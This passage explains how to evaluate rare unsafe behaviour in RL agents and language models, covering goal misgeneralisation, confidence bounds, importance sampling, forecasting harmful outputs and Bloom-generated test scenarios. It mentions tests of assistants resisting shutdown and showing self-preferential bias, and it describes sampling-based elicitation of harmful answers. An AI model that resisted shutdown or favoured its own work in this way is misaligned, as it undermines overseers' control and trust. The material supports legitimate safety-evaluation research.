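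Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in 2% of them greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. If the training set had the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000.

Weakening a coincidence does not always work so well. In a maze game, agents had to find cheese that was initially always in the upper right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear in training, and tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin could be anywhere in the 2% of levels that were altered.

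### Distinguishing levels defined

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the levels that matter here. Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal, and Ṽ(π, θ) its expected return under a proxy goal.

- A level θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises Ṽ(π, θ) also maximises V(π, θ).
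- A level θ is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximises Ṽ(π, θ) falls more than C short of the highest possible V(π, θ).

In the main example, a mouse has to reach cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing, because the best route to the corner is also the best route to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can go to the corner and stay there without getting the cheese, so the level is usually distinguishing.

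One exception is a level where walls completely cut off the cheese. Every policy then earns nothing, so the level can't reveal the agent's goal, wherever the cheese is. Also, because the definition requires only "at least one policy", a distinguishing level can expose the wrong goal but is not guaranteed to. A mouse heading for the corner might pass over the cheese on the way, just as CoinRun agents often collect the moved coin by accident.

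### Why ordinary training can ignore rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for their share in deployment. They focus mainly on cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

Ordinary training tries to maximise average return over the training levels. In practice it stops somewhere short of the maximum, and ε is the shortfall that it tolerates. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is good enough for training to accept and that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where

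V(π, deployment) < max V(deployment) − βC

A policy that always pursues the proxy loses no return on the non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most the whole return of 1 on the distinguishing levels, which make up a share α of training. Its average training return is therefore at most α below the maximum, which is within the tolerance ε.

Suppose α is 0.001, ε is 0.01, C is 0.5 and every deployment level is distinguishing. The policy loses at most 0.001 in training, which is too little to notice, but more than 0.5 in deployment.

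The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training an agent in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

### Training against the worst levels

Theorem 2 concerns a different kind of training, which uses regret. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best possible return and the return that the policy gets:

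G(π, Λ) = max V(Λ) − V(π, Λ)

Here Λ is a distribution of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the distribution that gives the current policy the most regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. If the policy π gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, then for every deployment distribution over the same set of levels,

V(π, deployment) ≥ max V(deployment) − ε

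An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If a policy's worst-case regret is at most ε, its regret is at most ε on every level, including those in deployment. If the policy lost a lot of reward by pursuing the proxy goal, the adversary would choose levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one, and the policy's regret would be high.

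The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the relevant levels and the reward is correct in them. It also weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level, because some regret may then be unavoidable.

Using low return instead of high regret to identify the worst levels would not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the cheese maze, for most values of α about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable. The agents rarely had any reward to learn from, so they failed even on ordinary levels.

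### Experiments with rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three maze environments on a 13 × 13 grid. For each environment, they wrote one generator that produced mostly distinguishing levels and another that produced non-distinguishing ones. They mixed the two in training, varying α from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ and also trying 0 and 1. They then tested the agents on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

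The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training produced agents that pursued the true goal.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

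Below these shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels. In the test levels, they competently went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they had learned to play the game but with the wrong goal. Even a perfect agent could not get a full score on the Cheese in the Corner test, because about 7% of the levels from the distinguishing generator (about 18 out of 256) are unsolvable.

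The agents that failed had often seen many distinguishing levels. Judging from the settings, ordinary training in Cheese in the Corner used roughly 1.5 million levels. With α at 1%, the cheese would have been away from the corner in about 15,000 of them, yet the agents still learned to go to the corner. In CoinRun, making 2% of levels distinguishing had been enough to prevent a similar failure.

#### The methods that choose their own levels

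The minimax-regret methods were PLR⊥ and ACCEL. PLR⊥ keeps a store of 4,096 levels, adds new ones with high estimated regret and trains the agent on levels from the store. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these changes could produce variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

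Both methods need to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible return in each level. One version calculated this return exactly with a maze-solving program. The other used the highest return any earlier version of the agent had achieved in that level.

In most cases, both methods selected distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the training mixture. In Cheese in the Corner with α at 1%, all the minimax-regret methods produced agents that pursued the cheese, while ordinary training failed to. ACCEL with exact regret worked well in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. With α at zero, it had no distinguishing levels to amplify and also failed. It succeeded at zero α only when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it make changes that created distinguishing levels.

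#### A ranking that reversed

In Keys and Chests, ordinary training did better than ACCEL with estimated regret. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by luck. The highest return so far is then well below the best possible return, which makes the estimated regret too low. ACCEL therefore passed over the levels the agent most needed. Its ability to multiply levels seems to have made this worse, since PLR⊥ was less affected.

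An evaluator who tested only the two cheese environments would have ranked ACCEL with estimated regret above ordinary training, and more seeds or test levels would have made that ranking look more certain. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that current estimates of regret are still not good enough to identify the most difficult levels.

#### What the thresholds depend on

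The thresholds of 1% and 10% are not general rules. Further experiments changed one part of the set-up at a time.

In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input normally shows the position of the dish six times and the position of the cheese once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues designed it this way to make the agent more likely to pursue the proxy goal. When the input showed the dish only once, all the methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust even at low values of α.

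Longer training also helped a little. With α at 0.1% in the same environment, agents from ordinary training gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring them close to what most of the minimax-regret methods achieved in 200 million. These results come from three seeds per condition.

### A test that misses the revealing levels

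The same rarity that allows an agent to learn the wrong goal can hide the fault in testing. Suppose one level in 1,000 from a generator is distinguishing, and an evaluator draws 100 levels at random. The probability that none of them is distinguishing is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

If one in 1,000 generated levels can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, about 90% of tests that use 100 random levels will contain no such level. Replaying the same 100 levels, or testing more agents on them, does not change this. Even with 1,000 random levels, about 37% of tests would contain no level that could reveal the wrong goal.

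Suppose the agent does harm in every distinguishing level and nowhere else, so its true unsafe rate over the generator's levels is 0.1%. The measured rate will be 0% in about 90% of tests and at least 1%, or at least ten times the true rate, in the rest. Random sampling is unbiased in the strict sense, because the average over many independent tests is correct, but any single test is unreliable for finding this fault.

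If the generator never produces a level that distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one, as with the original CoinRun, the measured rate of pursuing the wrong goal is zero. That rate is correct for the generator's levels, but it is a biased estimate for levels where the coin can be elsewhere, and sampling more levels from the same generator cannot correct the bias.

### Stratified test sets

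One solution is to divide the levels into groups, called strata, and test a fixed number from each. Suppose an agent's unsafe rate is 2% on ordinary levels and 80% on distinguishing levels, which are still one in 1,000. If an evaluator draws 200 levels at random, there is an 82% chance that none is distinguishing, and the evaluator will probably report a rate of about 2%. If the evaluator instead tests 100 levels from each stratum, they would typically see 2 harmful episodes on the ordinary levels and 80 on the distinguishing ones. The 95% interval for the rate on distinguishing levels would then be about 72% to 88%.

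Pooling the two strata would give 82 harmful episodes out of 200, or 41%, which describes neither the generator nor any particular deployment. To estimate the rate over the generator's levels, the evaluator has to weight each stratum by its natural share:

p = w₀p₀ + w₁p₁ = 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.80 ≈ 0.021

If each agent plays each level once, the variance of this estimate is

Var(p) = w₀²p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁

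where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of levels tested. The standard error here is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 200 levels drawn at random. The equal split makes the overall rate less precise because only half of the levels come from the stratum that dominates it. An evaluator who cares mainly about the overall rate should test more ordinary levels.

Estimating the weights often takes little computing, since generating a level takes far less than training agents. In the cheese maze, a program only has to check whether the cheese is in the corner. Sorting 100,000 generated levels would typically yield about 100 distinguishing levels, enough to estimate their share to within about a fifth of its true value and to fill the second stratum.

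### The objection that targeted levels are unnatural

A targeted test set contains only levels chosen to reveal a particular fault, like the 256 levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. A result of "80% unsafe" on such a set does not estimate how often the agent would cause harm in normal use. A random sample from the level generator has the same problem, because the generator's designer chooses the share of distinguishing levels, and that share may be very different in deployment.

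When the deployment share is unknown, the evaluator can report the two rates separately and show what they would imply together. For the agent in the example:

| Share of distinguishing levels in deployment | Overall unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 41% |

This calculation assumes that the targeted levels resemble the distinguishing levels that will occur in deployment. They are less likely to do so if an evaluator designs them by hand or with a special generator. For example, an agent may pass one set of distinguishing levels and fail another if the cheese is near the corner in one set and anywhere in the maze in the other. Filtering distinguishing levels from the ordinary generator's output avoids introducing such a difference, but this is impossible if the generator never produces such levels.

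Garcin and colleagues found that generating training levels without reference to a target distribution can shift the training distribution so far that agents do badly on the levels they were meant for. Their method instead fits a model to an initial set of levels and uses it to generate similar ones. In a gridworld, agents trained this way earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on held-out levels.

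#### Testing many possible goals

Targeted levels also test only for the faults that the evaluator has thought of. Levels with a moved coin show that CoinRun agents do not pursue the coin, but they do not show whether the agents are trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the agent's behaviour did not match these estimates.

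Testers can rely less on a single guess by varying a feature systematically. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 levels with the same walls and starting position but the cheese in a different place in each. Some agents that did well overall had blind spots, where they failed to get the cheese if it was in particular places. The maps of these blind spots show one agent per training condition, so another training seed might produce different ones.

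Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many possible goals at once. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested the agents on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

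The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

With 100 episodes per pair, the standard error of each choice rate is at most 5 percentage points if the episodes are independent. There is less evidence about the effects of training. The main analysis covers 108 agents, but each sequence of training goals produced only one agent, and the 96 agents with two stages of training started as copies of 12 agents. A difference between two sequences could therefore come from the training seed. Patterns that recur across many sequences are more reliable.

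Even 276 pairs cover only preferences between objects. Adversarial search, in which a program looks for levels where the agent fails, can find hazards that nobody listed, but it does not show how common such levels are.

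## What can be concluded when few or no failures are seen

Suppose an evaluator runs one trained agent once on each of 200 random lava-grid levels, and it never steps on the lava. The measured unsafe rate is 0%. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is also zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the agent never fails. But an agent that fails on one level in 200 would also have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.

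### The upper bound after no failures

If an agent's unsafe rate is p, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent has no failures in 200 levels, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1.49%. An agent with a higher failure rate would get through all 200 levels without a failure less than 5% of the time. For n levels, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

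| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The unsafe rate could be anything from zero up to the bound or, with bad luck, above it, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the rule of three to plan its tests. It calls for a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

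### Exact intervals for small counts

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to tests with some failures. For k failures in n trials, its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time:

P(X ≤ k | p_upper) = 0.025 and P(X ≥ k | p_lower) = 0.025

Here X is the number of failures, which follows a binomial distribution. With no failures, the two-sided 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound of 3/n because it allows only 2.5% error at the top instead of the full 5%.

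The table compares 95% intervals for 200 levels. The last row is the lava-grid example with 16 failures.

| Failures | Normal approximation | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.8% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 1 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 2 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.1% to 3.6% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% to 4.7% | 0.8% to 5.7% | 1.1% to 5.7% |
| 16 | 4.2% to 11.8% | 4.6% to 12.7% | 5.0% to 12.6% |

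The normal approximation fails for small counts because it uses the observed rate to calculate the standard error. If a sample has too few failures by chance, the estimate is too low and the interval is too narrow. The interval is also symmetrical around the estimate, so it can include negative failure rates, which are impossible.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The problem is much worse for rare failures. If the true unsafe rate is 1%, about 37% of tests on 100 levels will have no failures, and each of those tests will give a zero-width interval that misses the true rate.

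Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96. The Wilson interval contains every rate that would be compatible with the observed one, using the standard error that each of those rates implies.

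For a safety claim based on no failures, the exact bound is better than the Wilson bound. The one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, or 1.33% for 200 levels. An agent with that unsafe rate would have no failures in 200 levels 6.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% the evaluator meant to allow. A Bayesian bound that initially treats all rates as equally likely is almost identical to the exact one, because it only replaces n with n + 1.

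### What counts as a trial

Suppose an agent plays each of 100 levels ten times without a failure. If all 1,000 episodes are independent, the upper bound on its unsafe rate is 0.3%. But if the level determines the outcome, as it does when the agent and the grid are deterministic, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%.

Most cases lie between these extremes. With the intraclass correlation of 0.43 from the earlier worked example, the design effect reduces the 1,000 episodes to the equivalent of about 205 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the unsafe rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the unsafe rate varies between levels according to a beta distribution. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.9%.

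Both corrections need a value for the correlation, which the evaluator cannot estimate from a test without failures because every outcome is the same. Counting levels instead of episodes is safer unless the evaluator has a good estimate from similar agents. The resulting 3% bound is valid however strongly the episodes on a level are correlated.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an evaluation protocol for false alarms and found none among 20 components. This gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below the preset tolerance of 20%. Counting each component separately in each test regime gave no false alarms in 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive only.

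Published results do not always make the unit clear. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of individual responses that were harmful, although individual responses are what users receive.

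When a person or program adapts each attack to the agent's earlier answers, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if one expert makes a hundred attempts.

#### Training runs without an unsafe agent

For a claim about a training method, each training run is one trial. If an evaluator trains five agents and none is unsafe, up to 45% of the agents that the method produces could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence. If none of the agents is unsafe after ten runs, the bound is 26%. It falls below 10% after 29 such runs and below 5% after 59.

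Testing the five agents on more levels does not lower the 45% bound. When every agent in the sample has the same result, the t-interval and the bootstrap interval shrink to zero width, but this bound still leaves a range of possible values.

#### Many attempts at a task with several steps

Sometimes evaluators want to know whether an agent could complete a dangerous task if it kept trying, so success is the dangerous outcome. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. The testers had started each model ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and it had failed every time.

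If all four milestones are equally difficult, 40 failed attempts give a 97.5% confidence upper bound of 8.8% (1 − 0.025^(1/40)) on the chance of passing one milestone in one attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. Each attempt at a single milestone counts separately.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The test results then cover 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes are enough, and the same results cover only ten attempts.

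This calculation assumes that the agent can never do better in deployment than it did from the prepared states, whatever has happened earlier in the task. That assumption would fail if the agent learned from its mistakes, found a route that skipped a milestone, or had some hidden ability that made all its attempts succeed together.

### The cost of showing that harm is rare

Showing that an unsafe rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 independent levels without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. An evaluator who sees one failure can still show that the rate is below 0.1%, but needs about 4,740 levels in total, or about 6,300 after two failures.

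The evaluator must choose the number of levels in advance. Suppose someone plans to use 2,995 levels, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,740. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, more than the intended 5%.

Kaur examined eight test suites for language models. The largest had 2,100 items, so none was large enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. One of the suites, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts would give no harmful responses in 59% of tests of that size.

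A clean record can still be strong evidence about more common harms. Kaur compares two possible rates, p and half of p. A clean record multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If 520 prompts produce no failures, the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, because that result is only 0.073 times as likely at the higher rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the odds of the higher rate fall by only about 23%.

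### Searching for failures with a learned predictor

Random testing mostly runs the agent on levels it handles easily. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to predict where an agent would fail. They tested this approach on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall on a procedurally generated track, and on a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over.

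A typical fully trained humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so its failures were too rare to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on existing episodes from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often.

The software searches for a failure by generating many starting conditions and running the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this with new starting conditions until the agent fails. The table gives the median result for five agents in each task.

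| Task | Episodes to find a failure by random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For the humanoid, finding a failure at random took 77 hours on average. The guided search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The method depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one. If the final agent has a new kind of fault, the predictor may steer the search away from it. A simpler method, which replays the starting conditions that caused failures in training, found no failures for one of the humanoids because the agent had learned to handle all of those conditions. That agent could still fall from other starting conditions.

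A search that finds nothing does not give an upper bound on the unsafe rate, because the search does not choose levels at random. Its value as evidence depends on how well it separates safe agents from unsafe ones. In an example from Kaur, a procedure finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One search that finds nothing then reduces the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead finds harm in 85% of acceptable systems, the factor is only 1.5. Evaluators can estimate the detection rate for unsafe systems, 90% in this example, by running the search on systems they already know to be unsafe, but Kaur notes that laboratories rarely report this rate.

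### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous levels, but it corrects for doing so and therefore can estimate the unsafe rate. The evaluator draws levels from a new distribution q instead of the generator's distribution g, and gives each level x a weight:

w(x) = g(x)/q(x)

The estimate is the average of w(x) × y, where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A level that q makes 500 times more common counts 1/500 as much.

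Suppose one level in 1,000 from the generator has a narrow bridge over lava, and the evaluator draws bridge levels half the time. Each bridge level has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the agent fails on 80 of 100 bridge levels and none of 100 ordinary ones, the estimated unsafe rate is 80 × 0.002/200, or 0.08%. The estimated standard error is 0.007 percentage points. Random testing would need about 167,000 levels to be that precise.

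The same example shows how the method can go wrong. Each ordinary level has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a failure on just one of them would have raised the estimate from 0.08% to 1.08%. When q rarely includes some type of dangerous level, most tests will miss it and produce estimates that are too low, while a few will produce estimates that are much too high.

Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose q, drawing each starting condition with probability proportional to g times the square root of its predicted failure probability. This choice would give the lowest possible variance if the predictions were exact. They then measured how many episodes they needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Driving took 750 episodes instead of 11,000, a 14-fold reduction, and the humanoid took 15,000 instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction.

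Uesato and colleagues knew the true failure rates from separate tests with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, so they could check that importance sampling had not missed an important kind of failure. An evaluator with a new agent could not make this check. The researchers suggest also running ordinary random tests and using their result if they produce several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

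More efficient estimates can also help in choosing between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed in random testing, so there was no way to rank them. Importance sampling led to the choice of an agent that was more than three times as reliable.

#### Rare outputs from language models

A language model that samples its answers may respond harmfully to a request only once in thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next word. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

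To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues drew answers from an altered copy of the model that was more likely to respond harmfully. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and generally gave matching estimates. With it, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

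The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can, and the evaluator needs access to the model's weights. Another language model judges which answers are harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimate.

This method reduces the uncertainty from repeated attempts at one request, but not the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

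### Extrapolating from near-failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use a small test to predict the worst result among a much larger number of future requests. They estimated the probability that a model would fail on each request, rather than recording only whether it did. In a single attempt, a request with a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer will usually look as safe as one with a 0.001% chance, even though it is 100 times as likely to produce a harmful answer.

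They converted each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If one request in n has a score of at least ψ, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests an approximately straight line for the highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extended the line to larger values of n.

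For example, suppose one request in 100 has a failure probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If the line is extended, −ln p falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in n. The worst failure probability is therefore forecast to be about 0.56% among 10,000 requests and 2.1% among 100,000.

In tests of whether models would give dangerous chemical or biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful for an early warning, but a forecast of 1% could still mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all their tests of this kind, the method forecast too low a value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

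Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that is quick to calculate. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the true probability of harm may be higher. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key terms. In 75% of cases in that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

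The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so they could be too low if people adapt their attacks. Fitting a line to only ten points also makes the forecasts sensitive to which requests were in the test. The method needs near-failures, which a deterministic agent in a deterministic grid cannot have.

### Guarantees from 1,000 sampled trajectories

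Some researchers use sampled episodes to calculate a formal guarantee. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) tested agents that controlled a four-legged robot (Ant) or balanced a pole on a cart (CartPole). They sampled 1,000 trajectories (the sequence of states in each episode) and marked each as safe or unsafe. They then fitted a strict boundary and a looser one around the states that seemed safe.

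A generative model produced new states between the two boundaries, where the agent's safety was uncertain. Prashant and Easwaran used these states to choose starting points for further training, then recalculated the bounds. The table gives their lower and upper bounds on the probability of violating the safety rules, at 99.9% confidence.

| Task | Before further training | After further training |
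|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% |

Even the best of these results allows a violation in 15% of episodes. Counting violations would give similar precision, since 130 unsafe trajectories out of 1,000 give a 99.9% Wilson interval of about 10% to 17%. Unlike a count, the boundaries also describe the states from which the agent seems safe.

The guarantee comes from a theorem about optimization with random samples. For N trajectories, k violations and d fitted parameters, the violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

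C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + d − 1, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With no violations and one parameter, this reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, the same calculation as for a clean test record. For 1,000 trajectories and 99.9% confidence, the bound is 0.69%. With ten parameters it rises above 2%, because a boundary with more adjustable parts can fit the sampled trajectories more closely by chance.

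Prashant and Easwaran calculated their reported bounds with a shorter formula, which they present as a consequence of the theorem. With no violations and one parameter, this formula gives a bound of zero, which no finite sample can justify. Evaluators who see few violations should use the theorem itself.

Prashant and Easwaran's results also depend on the assumptions that every starting state is safe, that the strict region lies entirely inside the looser one, and that the sampled trajectories are representative of those in deployment.

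## Generated scenarios for testing language-model agents

A maze generator follows fixed rules, so an evaluator can count the levels it could produce, work out how common each type is, and recreate any level from its seed. For agents built on language models, another language model usually writes the test scenarios. An evaluator might ask it for 100 scenarios in which an assistant could resist being shut down. These scenarios also come from a probability distribution, but evaluators can learn about it only by generating many scenarios and reading them. The distribution also changes when they reword the request or switch models.

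*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that works this way. In Bloom, a "seed" is a configuration file, not a level seed or a training seed. It contains a description of the behaviour to test, example transcripts and the choice of models. Running Bloom twice with the same seed normally produces different scenarios. Gupta and colleagues recommend citing the seed with every result. Readers can then see which population the scenarios came from, but they would need the scenarios themselves to repeat the test exactly.

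### Bloom's four stages

In the first stage, understanding, a language model reads the description of the behaviour and any examples, and writes a longer account of what to look for. The later stages all use this account, so a misreading affects every scenario in the suite, and generating more scenarios does not average it out. A single example transcript also raised the measured rate of self-preferential bias, the tendency of a model to favour its own work when judging. The example showed the model being tested several items, labelled one as its own and asked it to pick the best. Without an example, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to write tests that were also reasonable but less direct, such as ranking three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method similar to Claude's.

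The second stage, ideation, produces the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 questions for a test of political bias, and repeated this three times. GPT-5's questions were nearly all neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative one. Letting the model search party websites made the questions more neutral and more focused on policy. An agent that gives slanted answers only to slanted questions would look less biased with GPT-5's questions than with Grok 4's. Few questions in any setting were about culture, so a bias confined to cultural questions could go undetected in all of these suites.

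In the third stage, rollout, a model plays the user and the tools and adapts to what the tested agent does, so two episodes from the same scenario can develop differently. The choice of model for this role can also shift the average score. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the role in the same 50 scenarios for each of three odd behaviours. They had told one copy of the tested model to show these behaviours. One behaviour was "increasing pep", which means growing more enthusiastic during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the instructed copy scored only about one point higher than the ordinary copy on the ten-point scale. With the other three models, the difference was about six points.

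The rollout model can also end an episode once it judges that it has elicited the behaviour. In tests of self-preferential bias that allowed up to 25 turns, it stopped too early in 45% of episodes.

In the fourth stage, judgment, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of episodes that score at least 7. When Gupta and colleagues had several models judge 50 transcripts five times each, the Claude models' scores almost never changed, but GPT-5's varied considerably. Averaging repeated judgments reduces this noise, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently wrong.

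To look for consistent errors, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and measured how closely each judge's ranking matched theirs. The correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's announcement of Bloom, it was 0.47 for GPT-5. The Claude judges had an advantage because the developers had refined the judge's instructions by studying Claude's mistakes. Rank correlation is also unaffected by constant shifts in scores. A judge that scored every transcript one point too high would have a nearly perfect correlation, but it would raise the elicitation rate by turning every 6 into a 7.

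### What a standard deviation over three suites shows

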